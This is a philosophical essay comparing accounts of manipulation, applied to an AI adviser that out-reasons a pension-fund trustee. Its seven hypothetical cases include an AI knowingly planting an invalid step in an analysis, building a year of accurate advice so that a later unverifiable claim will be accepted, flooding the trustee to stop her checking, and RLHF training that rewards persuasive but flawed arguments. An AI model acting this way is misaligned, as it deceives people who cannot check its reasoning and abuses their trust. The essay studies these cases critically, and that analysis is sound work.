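# Bypassing, trickery and vulnerability accounts of manipulation when an AI system out-reasons the person it influences

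## What a definition of manipulation has to do, and seven cases to test it on

In moral philosophy, manipulation is a way of getting someone to believe, want or do something. Philosophers commonly distinguish it from two other kinds of influence. Rational persuasion offers the person reasons or evidence to weigh, while coercion uses force, or threats so severe that nobody could reasonably expect her to resist. A colleague who shows you the figures is persuading you and a robber with a knife is coercing you, but a friend who makes you feel guilty about a sensible plan is doing neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026) opens with ten commonplace tactics that people ordinarily call manipulation, including charm, exaggeration, nagging, threats to sulk, and making a person doubt her own judgment so that she relies on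 yours. The literature on free will also uses the word for the wholesale reprogramming of a person's mind, which is a separate topic.

A definition of manipulation has to say what manipulation is, and not only that it lies between persuasion and coercion. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, uses the name "continuum model" for the view that everything between the two is manipulation, and suspects that it covers far too much. Someone who dresses up for a job interview neither gives the interviewers arguments nor coerces them, but it would be odd to call that manipulation. There is no agreement on what a definition should say instead. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of evidence that more than a hundred experts helped to prepare, calls the distinction between manipulation and rational persuasion contentious in practice.

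On the bypassing account, manipulation works around or subverts a person's rational capacities. On the trickery account, it is the attempt to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them, for example by giving her a false belief or making her feel unwarranted guilt. On the vulnerability account, it works by exploiting a weakness in how she decides. The philosopher Joel Rudinow wrote in 1978 of "playing upon a supposed weakness" of the target. More recently, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper about exposing manipulative tactics in language models, defines manipulation as influence that exploits vulnerabilities in how people make judgments. It also says that manipulators use those vulnerabilities to "bypass deliberative scrutiny", which combines the vulnerability and bypassing accounts, as applied work often does.

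A fourth idea is pressure. Nagging and emotional blackmail make refusing unpleasant without amounting to coercion, and they often involve no trick at all. Most philosophers who write about pressure consider it one form of manipulation among others, and a system doesn't need superior reasoning to nag. On a more recent proposal, the indifference account, whether an influence is manipulative depends on why the influencer chose it.

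### Two questions about manipulation

Philosophers separate the identification question, which is what forms of influence are manipulative, from the evaluation question, which is when manipulation is wrong and why. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why the two are separate. An interrogator manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Most people would excuse him, but few would say that he therefore hadn't manipulated her.

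The two answers still constrain each other. Suppose someone defines manipulation as all influence other than persuasion and coercion, and adds that manipulation is always wrong. Then only rational persuasion is ever permissible, and even a warm smile at the start of a meeting is wrong. At least one of the two claims has to be revised. Few philosophers define manipulation as wrongful influence, though doing so would settle both questions at once. Allen Wood has given a good reason not to. Moral argument goes better when a word like "manipulation" refers to facts about a situation that can then serve as reasons for condemning it. If "manipulative" just meant "wrongful", calling an influence manipulative would give nobody a reason to object to it.

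This section is about how to identify manipulation. Whether an AI system may sometimes manipulate people for their own good is a separate question, but people's answers to it can easily affect how they define manipulation. For example, people who say "that wasn't manipulation" often mean that it was, but that they don't mind.

### Capability asymmetry and its degrees

The usual description of rational persuasion assumes that the person being persuaded can scrutinise the evidence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a study of how to measure manipulation by AI models, describes rational persuasion as succeeding only if the evidence withstands the person's own scrutiny. Among humans the assumption is mostly safe, because a patient who cannot judge a surgeon's reasoning can usually find another surgeon who can. It fails under capability asymmetry, a gap in ability so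 large that the person cannot tell the influencer's sound arguments from its unsound ones by examining them.

The gap comes in degrees. When it is small, the person can check the argument if she works at it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost 2026), a paper on whether people could hold a superintelligent authority to account, gives the example of a judge's 200-page opinion. The opinion may be hard to read, but a sufficiently diligent reader can follow it because judge and reader have the same kind of mind. Rost calls such asymmetries bounded. Central banks are another example. Legislators know less about monetary policy than central bankers do, but with help from staff economists they can see whether the bank is meeting its inflation target and judge the reasons it gives.

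Further along, the person can check only some of the steps and takes the rest on trust. How much her checking helps depends on where the mistakes are.

At the far end, the reasoning doesn't help her, and she can judge only the source, by how often it has been right and whose interests it serves. Rost draws on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who holds that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. On that view, people can judge an authority by its track record without understanding its reasoning. But Rost thinks a vastly more capable agent can anticipate and shape the measures others would use to assess its record. Rost sets no sharp threshold between bounded and radical asymmetry, but the gap becomes radical at about the point where the overseers can no longer evaluate the agent independently.

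Secrecy is a different obstacle from incomprehensibility. A Wisconsin court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, although its developer kept its workings a trade secret. The program was a simple statistical model, and anyone with the file could have understood it. Rost calls this opacity, and the remedy is disclosure or better tools. Incomprehensibility is the asymmetry that causes trouble for definitions of manipulation. It remains when a person has all the reasoning in front of her and still cannot follow it.

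*AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026), from January, lists an "intelligence asymmetry" among the advantages that AI agents have over the people they talk to, and warns that such agents will soon out-reason and out-plan us in pursuit of their conversational goals. By November, mathematics had an example of reasoning that hardly anyone can read. On the 20th, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in the subject, which he had produced with the company's model Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each inference. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement issued the next day, certifies that the proof is correct. According to Landymore (2026), in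 *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a prose version would run to some 60,000 pages, and Alpöge has issued no paper to explain the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to work that helps explain its new ideas.

The mathematicians' confidence in the proof does not depend on Claude's reputation. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which is short. Two independent tools then confirmed that the code proved this statement, and several separately written programs checked the proof. Two of those programs have themselves been formally proved never to accept a false proof. Few people who take advice from an AI system can check it this way. No program can check an argument about what commercial property will earn over thirty years, so someone who cannot follow such an argument has little basis for believing it except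 trust in the adviser.

### What counts for and against a definition

A definition of manipulation can give a false positive by classing an innocent influence as manipulative, as the continuum model does with the clean shirt. It can also give a false negative by missing an influence that is manipulative. Some writers define manipulation as hidden influence, and Klenk's counterexample is the "roach motel", a website that makes cancelling a subscription so tiresome that customers give up. The website manipulates customers even though they often know what it is doing to them.

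Klenk distinguishes two standards for choosing among definitions. Under the narrow criterion, a definition is appropriate if it captures all and only the cases of manipulation, whether or not it is useful to engineers or regulators. Under the broad criterion, moral and practical considerations also count. For example, if manipulation must be hidden, then exposing it ends it, and the natural remedy is to train potential victims to spot it. Klenk thinks this shifts the burden from the perpetrator to the victim, which is a moral reason against the definition in addition to the cases it gets wrong. Usefulness can also conflict with accuracy. Zachary Kenton and colleagues, writing about the safety of language models in 2021, chose a deliberately wide definition, reasoning that a design that guards against more is safer, but granted that their definition might be too wide. Klenk leaves open how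 much weight usefulness should have against accuracy.

A definition has applicability if someone could find out the facts on which its verdict depends. As Klenk points out, the sentence "you promised to give it to me!" may belong to a guilt trip or to an ordinary conversation. You can't tell which from the words alone. You might be able to tell from the motive behind them, but motives and aims can't be observed directly. A definition of manipulation that mentions them can still be correct, even about a case that nobody is in a position to recognise. The law, for example, rightly defines perjury partly by what the witness believed, even though juries can have trouble finding that out. A lack of applicability is no defect by the narrow criterion, but it may be a serious one by the broad criterion, especially for a regulator who has to prove that manipulation occurred.

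To identify either kind of error, we must already be able to tell, in enough cases, which influences are manipulative. For that we rely on considered judgment, and surveys do not yet add much to it. Klenk describes the empirical study of how people draw the line as still in its infancy. In the research behind *Public perceptions of manipulations on behavior outside of awareness*, participants rated real-world situations for how far someone was manipulating behaviour without people's awareness, which is rather unlike an adviser openly presenting an argument. Surveys also could not settle the question. Klenk observes that if an AI system persuaded its users that covert influence was a legitimate form of persuasion, we should not revise our theory of manipulation to match their view.

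Felicia Ackerman and, more recently, Shlomo Cohen hold that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions covers everything we call manipulation. Cohen also thinks that the difference between manipulation and innocent influence is a matter of degree. They may be right, but someone who faces a particular influence still wants guidance on whether it is manipulative, and it is fair to ask how well each account provides it.

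### The seven cases

Ana is a trustee of a pension fund. An AI system gives her a 400-page analysis which concludes that the fund should sell its property holdings. She is able and conscientious, but she can check only about four pages, or 1% of it. If one page contains a fatal mistake and she picks her pages at random, she has a 1% chance of finding it. If fifty pages contain mistakes, she has about a 40% chance of finding at least one. Both figures assume that she would recognise a mistake when she saw it. Her checking therefore gives her some protection against general sloppiness but almost none against a single well-placed error. She relies on deference for the rest, which means she accepts a claim because of who or what makes it, without assessing the reasons that bear on the claim itself.

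1. *Sound argument.* The analysis is sound, the system holds it to be sound, and Ana accepts it on the strength of the system's record.
2. *Planted flaw.* Ana receives the same analysis with one step altered. The step is invalid, and the system knows that it is.
3. *False simplification.* In place of the 400 pages, the system tells Ana a short story about the property market that it knows to be false in detail. It tells the story in order to lead her to a conclusion that is true.
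4. *Argument chosen for effect.* The argument is sound, but the system picked it only because it predicted that this argument would move her.
5. *Trained-in error.* The argument is flawed and the system does not know it. The system produced the argument because its training rewarded approval.
6. *Trust built for later use.* For a year the system gives Ana accurate advice. It does so in order that she will one day accept a single claim that she cannot check.
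7. *Overload.* Everything that the system sends Ana is true, and it sends so much that she stops checking, which is what the volume is for.

Several of these descriptions mention what the system knows or aims at, but we can use them without deciding whether AI systems have minds. Here, a system knows a step is invalid if it has worked out that the step fails and would not rely on it in its own calculations. It does one thing in order to bring about another if it selected the action because of the result it predicted.

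Ana may be unable to tell apart the sound argument, the planted flaw, the argument chosen for effect and the trained-in error. In each case she has a long document, the four pages she checked are in order, and the system has a good record. The cases differ in the pages she did not check and in how the document was produced. They therefore raise the question of applicability even before we consider any particular account of manipulation.

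Most people would say the sound argument is not manipulation. Ana trusts a source that has earned her trust, much as a patient trusts a good doctor, and the source tells her the truth. Most would call the planted flaw manipulation, since the system knowingly passes off a bad argument as a good one to someone who cannot tell the difference. They would say the same of trust built for later use, although every piece of advice during the year was accurate. A good record ordinarily entitles Ana to defer, but here the system built the record so that it could use her deference later. The description leaves open whether the final claim is true, and the reaction is no doubt stronger if it is false. The overload case contains no falsehoods, but the system uses the truth to prevent the little checking Ana could have done.

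People disagree about the false simplification, partly because they are answering different questions. Teachers tell children that electrons circle the nucleus like planets, and nobody accuses them of manipulation. Perhaps the system is only doing what any expert does for a layman. But Ana does not know that the story is false, and she is about to act on it with other people's money. Some people clear the system because she ends up with a true conclusion, but a good result may show only that the manipulation was excusable. Philosophers who argue about "nudges", the small changes in presentation that governments and doctors use to steer people towards better choices, do not consider the question settled once someone has shown that the nudge benefits its target.

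In the case of the argument chosen for effect, the dispute is over where manipulation lies. If it lies in what reaches the person, Ana was not manipulated, because she received a sound argument that an honest adviser might also have given her. If it lies in how the influencer chose the argument, she may have been, because the system would have sent her rubbish had it predicted that rubbish would work better. Claudia Mills, an early writer on the subject, says that a manipulator cares about reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", and a good reason can also be used as a lever. But advocates and teachers choose among sound arguments with their audience in mind every day, and a definition that condemned them all would produce many false positives.

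The trained-in error raises the question of whether manipulation requires intention. Bengio and colleagues warn that current training methods may reward models for manipulating users. They mention reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Raters approve of arguments that look good to them, so where they cannot check an argument properly, training can favour looking good at the expense of being good, even if nobody intends it. Ana then gets a persuasive, faulty argument, as she does with the planted flaw, but here nothing in the system registers the fault. Many people find it natural to say that manipulation requires intent, and they will call this case a mistake. Others point out that people can also manipulate without quite meaning to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites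 Kate Manne's example of Joan, who showers neglectful relatives with extravagant gifts and makes them feel guilty, with no conscious intention of doing so. If Joan manipulates her relatives, manipulation does not require a conscious plan, and the question becomes what it requires instead, perhaps a looser sort of aim in the system or carelessness on the part of the people who trained it.

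## Manipulation as bypassing rational agency

Manipulation contrasts with rational persuasion, which suggests that it works without the person weighing any reasons. The usual example is an advert that flashes "Drink Coke" too briefly for anyone to notice and makes the audience go and buy some. Subliminal advertising almost certainly doesn't work that well, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, but if it did, nearly everyone would call it manipulation. The obvious explanation would be that it changed what people did without engaging their capacity to think about it.

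Todd's (2013) encyclopedia entry *Manipulation* draws a similar contrast with coercion. A robber who demands your money or your life wants you to think about his threat, because he expects you to find it an overwhelming consideration. His threat therefore goes through your capacity for deliberation, as a charity worker's appeal does. If manipulation goes around that capacity, it differs from both coercion and persuasion in the same respect. Todd calls this conception of manipulation promising.

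Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, considers the dominant view among philosophers to be that manipulation either bypasses or "subverts" the rational capacities. He finds versions of this view in the work of Marcia Baron, Patricia Greenspan, Claudia Mills and the medical ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, among others. He suspects that part of its appeal comes from a bad argument. People think manipulation is wrong and rational persuasion is innocent or even admirable, so they conclude that nothing can be both manipulation and rational persuasion. The argument assumes that giving someone good reasons is always innocent, which Gorin denies.

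*Defining Manipulation* (2025) takes a related view, describing manipulation as influence that does not respect its victim's "capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". This description is broader than bypassing, since trickery also fails to respect that capacity, and the paper claims only that it captures many cases. Philosophers who say that manipulation bypasses reason often don't make clear whether they are defining manipulation or describing what it tends to do. The difference matters because a few counterexamples would refute a definition but not necessarily a claim about a tendency.

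### The definition in Anthropic's constitution

At least one AI company has adopted a definition of this type. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its model Claude. It defines manipulation as an attempt to influence someone's beliefs or actions "through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". This definition dates from January 2026, and in late November Anthropic's web page for the constitution still presented it as the final authority on the company's vision for the model.

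If bypassing someone's rational agency is what makes a means "illegitimate", the word adds nothing and this is a plain bypassing account. If illegitimacy is a further condition, then some ways of bypassing a person's reason are legitimate, and we need to know which. Askell and colleagues do list legitimate means. Claude may share evidence, provide demonstrations, give well-reasoned arguments, and appeal to emotion or self-interest where the appeal is accurate and relevant. It may not bribe people into thinking something true, or use techniques that exploit their psychological weaknesses or biases.

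In practice, you would mostly use the list to decide which influences are manipulative. For example, you could judge whether a frightening but truthful health warning is manipulative by asking whether the fear was accurate and relevant, without knowing what the warning bypassed. The ban on exploiting weaknesses belongs to the vulnerability account.

A list of permitted means helps less when each step is permitted but the plan as a whole is not. In the case of trust built for later use, the system spends a year giving Ana evidence and well-reasoned arguments, all of which are on the list. Askell and colleagues add that it is a red flag for manipulation if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable telling them about, or that it expects they would be upset to discover. This heuristic would catch Ana's case, because the system could hardly tell her why it had spent a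 year giving her good advice. But the heuristic concerns secrecy and resentment, and someone could apply it without any view about rational agency. Askell and colleagues grant that the line between manipulative and respectful influence can be complicated, and they expect the problem to matter more as AI systems gain stronger epistemic advantages over people.

### What "bypass" could mean

Taken literally, the claim is that the victim's rational capacities play no part in what she does. Hypnosis as films portray it would be like this. Philosophers who write about free will have invented purer examples. In one of Harry Frankfurt's, a man called Black has equipment that can control Jones's brain and so determine what Jones chooses. In one of Alfred Mele's, a dean hires psychologists to brainwash a lecturer called Beth into working harder. Eric Cave describes a less exotic kind of manipulation,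 which engages motives the victim is not conscious of having, but he doesn't claim that all manipulation is like that.

Almost nothing that people ordinarily call manipulation meets this standard. Someone who gives in to flattery, guilt or a friend's sulking has usually thought about what to do, though not very well. None of the ten everyday tactics listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy completely shuts out the victim's reasoning. Todd doubts that science-fiction cases involve manipulation in quite the same sense. Neuroscientists who steer Jones through a chip in his brain do manipulate him, but in the way an engineer manipulates the controls of a machine, and nobody would call the engineer "manipulative". The literal reading therefore best fits the cases that have the least to do with advice and argument.

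The bypassing account also gives false positives. Todd's example is a man who wears cologne on a date, hoping that the woman he is meeting will feel attracted to him without reflecting on whether the smell is a reason to be. Most people would not say that he is manipulating her. Todd suggests two explanations. The man is not using any special knowledge of her psychology, and people who agree to go on a date know that this sort of thing happens and can be on their guard. Either explanation may be correct, but both appeal to something other than whether the influence bypassed her reason, so a definition that used them to exclude this case would no longer rely on bypassing alone.

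On a less demanding reading, manipulation only has to escape the person's awareness. The political theorist Alan Ware proposed in 1981 that the victim of manipulation does not know or understand how someone is influencing her. Alan Strudler later described it as changing someone's behaviour through a chain of events that works only because she is unaware of it, though he offered this as a sufficient condition, not a full definition. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum give the best-known account of manipulation as hidden influence. This reading fits misdirection, gaslighting and many of the biases that psychologists study, but it fits poorly with nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, which are hard to miss.

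Perhaps a manipulator can influence someone openly as long as he hides his intention. Radim Belohrad holds that a manipulator always projects intentions that differ from his real ones, and Gregory Whitfield that a manipulator uses methods that obscure his intentions and let him deny them. Iago fits this description, because Othello knows that Iago is talking to him about his wife but takes him for a friend. But a teenager who nags his parents for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor its purpose, and it isn't clear that he would stop being manipulative if he lost the ability to deny it.

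According to Joseph Raz, manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". One version of this idea holds that the victim does deliberate, but the manipulator has introduced a non-rational influence into her deliberation. This version counts guilt trips as manipulation, whether or not the victim notices them, but it also counts many things that seem innocent. Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby's counterexample is the graphic portrayal of the effects of smoking. If a smoker already knows every fact that such a picture conveys, it influences her entirely through disgust and fear, yet it is not obviously manipulative. Moral argument has the same feature. When we ask someone to imagine being on the receiving end of what she is about to do, we often appeal more to her feelings than to any fact she has overlooked.

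One could reply that disgust and fear are part of reason when they suit their object. A smoker who feels no fear is arguably less rational for it. On this view the pictures are not manipulative, but the bypassing account now needs a criterion for telling rational appeals to emotion from manipulative ones, and that is close to what we wanted from a definition of manipulation. Anthropic's phrase "accurate and relevant" is a reasonable first attempt, but it makes the distinction depend on whether the emotion fits the facts, which is how the trickery account draws it.

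### Gorin's argument

The remaining possibility is that manipulation engages a person's reason but damages it in the process. Gorin tests this idea at length. He attacks the view that manipulation necessarily either bypasses or subverts the rational capacities of the person influenced. One clear case of manipulation that does neither is enough to refute that view.

Gorin defines the rational capacities as those that enable people to assess and revise their beliefs in accordance with basic logic, and to evaluate their options for what to believe and do by criteria from their own beliefs, values and preferences. These capacities also enable people to adjust those beliefs, values and preferences in light of new information, and to act on their judgments about what they have most reason to do. Gorin intends this definition to be uncontroversial, and most defenders of the view could accept it.

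He deals with bypassing briefly, using a case he calls Election. Jones is running for president and needs the votes of religious conservatives. He quotes Scripture while arguing for his platform, though he is very sceptical that God exists or that Scripture is true. If voters support him because of the quotations, he has plausibly manipulated them. But he has not bypassed their reason, because his plan works only if they notice the references, infer that he shares their outlook, and see that as a reason to vote for him.

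A defender will say that Jones subverted the voters' reason because he wanted them to do what they probably would not have done if they had been better informed. Gorin then considers three possible meanings of "subvert", each broader than the last.

The narrowest is active interference, in which the manipulator produces a psychological state incompatible with the proper working of the victim's rational capacities. It describes two cases well. In Theater, a reluctant companion on the way to a play stirs up your compulsive tendency to check the stove, and you turn back against your own settled judgment about how to spend the evening. In Legislation, officials use a compliant media to frighten the public before they introduce a bill that will increase their own power, and the frightened citizens give too much weight to the bill's promise of security.

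The account of manipulation as bypassing rational agency doesn't fit the case called Futile Treatment. Ms. Jackson is ninety and has perhaps six months to live. She wants an expensive treatment for a non-life-threatening ailment, but her doctor has already decided that a younger or healthier patient should have it. He doesn't want to hurt her by saying so. He knows that people react differently to the same figures depending on how someone presents them, so he tells her that 10 per cent of patients do not survive the treatment, rather than that 90 per cent do. She judges it too risky and turns it down. Everything he said was true, and he did not make her panic or trigger a compulsion. He exploited an existing flaw in human reasoning.

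Some defenders of nudges would dispute that this is manipulation, because a doctor has to present the figures in some way, and any way he chooses will push the patient in one direction or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers cannot help bumping into one another. A man on his way to a job interview uses this as cover to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable does not excuse him. The same is true of the doctor, who had to frame the figures somehow but picked this frame for its effect on the patient.

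To account for Ms. Jackson's case, Gorin considers what the rational capacities are for instead of how the damage to them arises. On the narrow purpose reading, their function is to help a person achieve her ends, given her current beliefs, values and preferences. A manipulator subverts them if he changes her behaviour through a process that impedes this function, whether or not he created the impediment. Ms. Jackson wants to maximise her chances of better health and a longer life, and believes that no treatment is futile. By her own standards, she should have insisted on the treatment, but the framing of the figures prevented her from seeing that.

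Gorin gives two counterexamples to the narrow purpose reading. In one, a doctor uses the same framing effect on a severely depressed patient, to bring her to a decision that fits her considered judgments but is hard for her to make while ill. The trick does what her rational capacities would have done, so it hardly impedes their function. Gorin thinks that the doctor manipulates her patient but does nothing wrong. Some readers will feel that this isn't manipulation, and he suspects that they feel this only because the doctor does nothing wrong.

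The other is Lucrative Suicide. Jacques believes in God, and has concluded after long reflection that without God his life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, looks for the strongest arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. James did not cause panic or exploit a bias. On the narrow reading, Jacques's rational capacities did exactly what they are for, given what he believed and valued.

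Many people will object that Jacques should never have believed that a godless life isn't worth living. The wide purpose reading accommodates this objection, because it takes the function of the rational capacities to be guiding a person towards behaviour supported by whatever reasons there are, including reasons that play no role in her current beliefs and preferences. Mills held a similar view when she described manipulators as passing off bad reasons as good ones. Strictly, James doesn't do that, because he never tells Jacques that God's non-existence is a reason to die. Gorin therefore amends her account to also cover someone who exploits a mistake his victim has already made. The amended account correctly counts James as a manipulator.

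Gorin then uses Mills's remark about causal levers against her. She adds that a bad reason can work as well as a good one, but the converse is also true. A manipulator who cares only about what works will use a good reason whenever it works better, and he will then have no bad reason to disguise. Gorin gives two examples.

In Trust Me, someone plans to tell you a lie so egregious that you might not believe it, so he first spends two months trying to win your trust. He gives you sensible advice and sound arguments, tells you easily verified truths, and criticises other people when they lie. Then he has to leave the country for good and never tells the lie. Gorin thinks it plausible that the man was manipulating you throughout. Yet the man did everything he could to help you form true beliefs and act sensibly. You even had good reason to trust him. His plan to lie might have been a reason not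 to, but because he had to leave, he was never going to tell you the lie.

In Gorin's example Global Warming, a presidential candidate called Green cares only about cutting greenhouse gases but knows she would lose if she campaigned mainly on that. She consults pollsters, adopts the most popular positions on everything else, and argues for them persuasively. After she wins, she aggressively pursues environmental policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin stipulates that the popular positions were also the correct ones, so people who voted for her platform did what they had good reason to do. He still thinks she acted manipulatively. He concludes that people can use good reasons and sound arguments to manipulate, so the dominant view is false.

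### Can a defender reject the last two cases?

The argument now depends on whether Green and the would-be liar are manipulators. Green is easier to explain away. If she conceals her environmental plans during the campaign, her voters lack a fact that bears on their choice, and those who care enough about it vote against their own ends. That is subversion on the narrow purpose reading, and a defender can say that manipulation must subvert reason in at least one of Gorin's senses, though not always the same one. If she is open about her plans but doesn't dwell on them, she is offering voters several things they want along with one they don't. It is not obvious that she manipulates anybody in that case, since much of democratic politics consists of candidates adopting positions because they are popular.

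The remaining concern is that Green may be arguing for policies she doesn't believe in. Some political theorists would object to that alone. Keith Dowding's conditions for persuasion in a democracy, for example, rule out appeals to reasons the speaker doesn't accept. If Dowding is right, such insincerity is a fault in the speaker, but it doesn't establish whether anything has gone wrong with the audience's reasoning.

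Trust Me is harder to dismiss, because the would-be liar has already won your trust, as he set out to do. A defender might say that the two months were only preparation, and that someone who studies a bank's routines has not yet robbed it, but the comparison is weak because the liar has already got something out of you. A defender might also say that a person who hands over medicine has poisoned nobody, even if he would have handed over poison had it suited him. That doesn't help either, because the medicine here was the first stage of a plan to poison you, meant to make you drink whatever came later.

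A better reply is that your reasoning did go wrong, because you came to believe falsely that the would-be liar was advising you in good faith. Gorin states the wide purpose reading in terms of behaviour, and your behaviour was well supported, but the first rational capacity he lists is the assessment of beliefs. If the function of our rational capacities includes getting at the truth about the people who advise us, the would-be liar impeded it.

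I think this is the most promising defence, but it proves expensive.

Many honest advisers have motives they don't mention. A junior colleague may give her manager excellent advice only because she wants a promotion, while he thinks she does it out of loyalty. She encouraged this false belief, but few people would say that she manipulates him every time she gives him good advice. To count the would-be liar as a manipulator but not her, a defender of the bypassing account has to say which hidden motives matter. The natural answer is that it depends on what the adviser plans to do with the trust, which is a fact about the adviser's purposes rather than the other person's rational capacities.

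Gorin supports his verdict by arguing that if you read the man's journal a year later, you could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating you. That carries some weight, but you can be upset by a discovery without having been manipulated. You might be just as upset to learn that a friend had given you good advice out of pity. Anthropic's heuristic has the same limitation. Dowding and Oprea use a "hypothetical disclosure test" only to measure how manipulative an influence is. They use two other conditions, which they call Suitable Reason and Testimonial Honesty, to decide whether it is manipulative.

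Gorin probably claims too much when he adds that each good choice you made on the man's advice was partly a product of manipulation. If the man told you to see a dentist about your toothache and you went, it is odd to say that he manipulated you into going. It is much less odd to say that he manipulated you into trusting him, and the argument needs only this weaker claim. So a defender of the bypassing account can reject Green as a counterexample, but to reject Trust Me he must say that a campaign to win someone's confidence in order to abuse it is not manipulation until the abuse begins. Ana's case, in which the system builds trust for later use, raises the same problem for him, except that the system does eventually make its claim. The advice itself would not have revealed the plan in either case, which is why Gorin needs the journal.

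### Accounts on which manipulation harms reasoning without bypassing it

Even those who accept Gorin's counterexamples tend to feel that manipulation is somehow opposed to reason. Several philosophers have tried to keep that idea while dropping the claim about bypassing. Jason Hanna suggested in 2015 that manipulation, or at least some types of it, is the intentional use of non-rational means that "affect the target's deliberation for the worse". The smoking pictures don't meet the last condition, since they presumably improve a smoker's deliberation. Nor does the doctor who helps her depressed patient reach the decision she would have wanted, though Gorin counts this as manipulation. But sound arguments are rational means, so Hanna's proposal does not cover Trust Me.

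In later work quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gorin describes manipulation as "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons", and adds that this failure need not involve bypassing or subverting anyone's rationality. The idea seems to be that a manipulator's arguments are good only when good arguments happen to serve him. The man in Trust Me would have flattered you if flattery had been a surer way to gain your trust. The word "deliberately" fits him awkwardly, since he took great care to give good advice. But he cared about the reasons only as a means, and that is a fact about how he chose to influence you.

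Massimo Renzo's 2025 account is the most developed of the group. On his view, the manipulator intentionally exploits the victim's capacity to act for reasons in order to undermine her efforts to respond adequately to her reasons for action. She can fall short by failing to do what she has reason to do or by doing it for the wrong reason. Jones in Election, for example, needs voters who are trying to choose well, and he turns their attempt to his own advantage. Iago's plot likewise depends on Othello caring about evidence of his wife's fidelity.

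Because people can do the right thing for the wrong reason, Renzo's account has an advantage over views that look only at where the victim ends up. The depressed patient makes the right decision, but because of how the doctor presented a number, so on Renzo's account the doctor may well have manipulated her. The false simplification is similar. If Ana sells the property because of a story that is false in detail, she does what she has reason to do, but not for the reasons that make it right. Whether this counts as manipulation depends on whether the system meant to interfere with her response to those reasons or to give her the closest approximation of them that she could use.

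Renzo's account has more difficulty with Trust Me. During the two months, you do sensible things for good reasons, and your trust rests on the man's good record. But he intends you to fall short eventually, when he tells the lie. He was manipulating you all along if the sound advice counts as the first stage of a single act of interference, but not if each piece of advice is a separate act. The account as stated doesn't specify how to divide up his conduct.

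The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a further difficulty for all these successors. Philosophers use "reasons" in many senses, including objective, subjective, moral and prudential, so anyone who defines manipulation as interference with our response to reasons has to specify which sense they mean. The choice affects which cases count as manipulation. Ms. Jackson's doctor drew her away from what her own values gave her reason to do, but if another patient had a stronger moral claim to the treatment, he also led her to do what she had moral reason to do. When James gave Jacques arguments against God, he helped Jacques respond to his subjective reasons, but may have led him disastrously away from his objective ones.

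The choice of sense matters a good deal when the victim cannot check what she is told. In the case of the planted flaw, Ana has good reason to accept the conclusion given everything she knows, and she responds to that reason sensibly. Judged against the analysis itself, however, the argument gives her no good reason to accept it.

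## Whether reason is bypassed when the person cannot follow the argument

When Ana reads the analysis with the planted flaw, she thinks quite hard about it. She finds no problems in her four pages, recalls how often the system has been right, and concludes that the fund should sell. Whether the system bypassed her reason depends on how much of this thinking counts as using her reason.

If any conscious weighing of considerations counts as using reason, then the system engaged the person's reason and did not manipulate her, according to the bypassing account. An adviser that works by argument would then hardly ever manipulate anyone, because it relies on people thinking about what it tells them.

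Suppose instead that Ana uses her reason only if she assesses the first-order reasons, the considerations that bear directly on whether the fund should sell. She did that for 1% of the analysis, so on this view the system bypassed her reason. The argument with the planted flaw then counts as manipulation, which is the right result, but so does the sound argument, since she checked no more of it. Most reliance on experts would also count as manipulation. Few patients have assessed the trials behind the tablets they take, and a juror who believes a DNA analyst has not usually assessed the chemistry.

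Klenk makes a similar point about testimony in general. Once people think well of a source, they often accept what it tells them without conscious deliberation. If bypassing someone's rationality means bypassing conscious deliberation, then testimony often does so, yet it is unlikely to be manipulation. Klenk therefore counts testimony as a false positive for this account of manipulation.

Some recent work on AI leans towards the demanding reading. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* includes a scrutiny test for rational persuasion, and even the sound argument fails it because Ana never scrutinised 396 of the pages. The sound argument need not be manipulation, though, because the paper's definition covers only influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for example by misrepresenting information. Only the planted flaw misrepresents anything,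 but that is a difference in what the system did, and it leaves open whether Ana reasoned any differently.

### The matched pair

The sound argument and the planted flaw differ by one step on a page that Ana did not read. A critic can use them to argue against a whole family of accounts:

1. Everything in Ana's thinking is the same in both cases.
2. An account that considers only the target's thinking must therefore give the same verdict on both.
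3. The planted flaw is manipulation and the sound argument is not.
4. So an account that considers only the target's thinking gets at least one of the two cases wrong.

The first premise holds only if the invalid step lies outside the four pages, or at least escapes Ana's notice. If she spots it, the attempt fails and the case is a different one. A more interesting objection is that a sound argument may let Ana know that the fund should sell, while a flawed one would not, even if selling happens to be right. Philosophers who count knowing as a state of mind will say that her mind differs between the cases. Tyler Burge similarly holds that a hearer's justification for believing what someone tells her depends partly on how well justified the speaker is, so Ana could be fully justified in the sound case but not in the flawed one.

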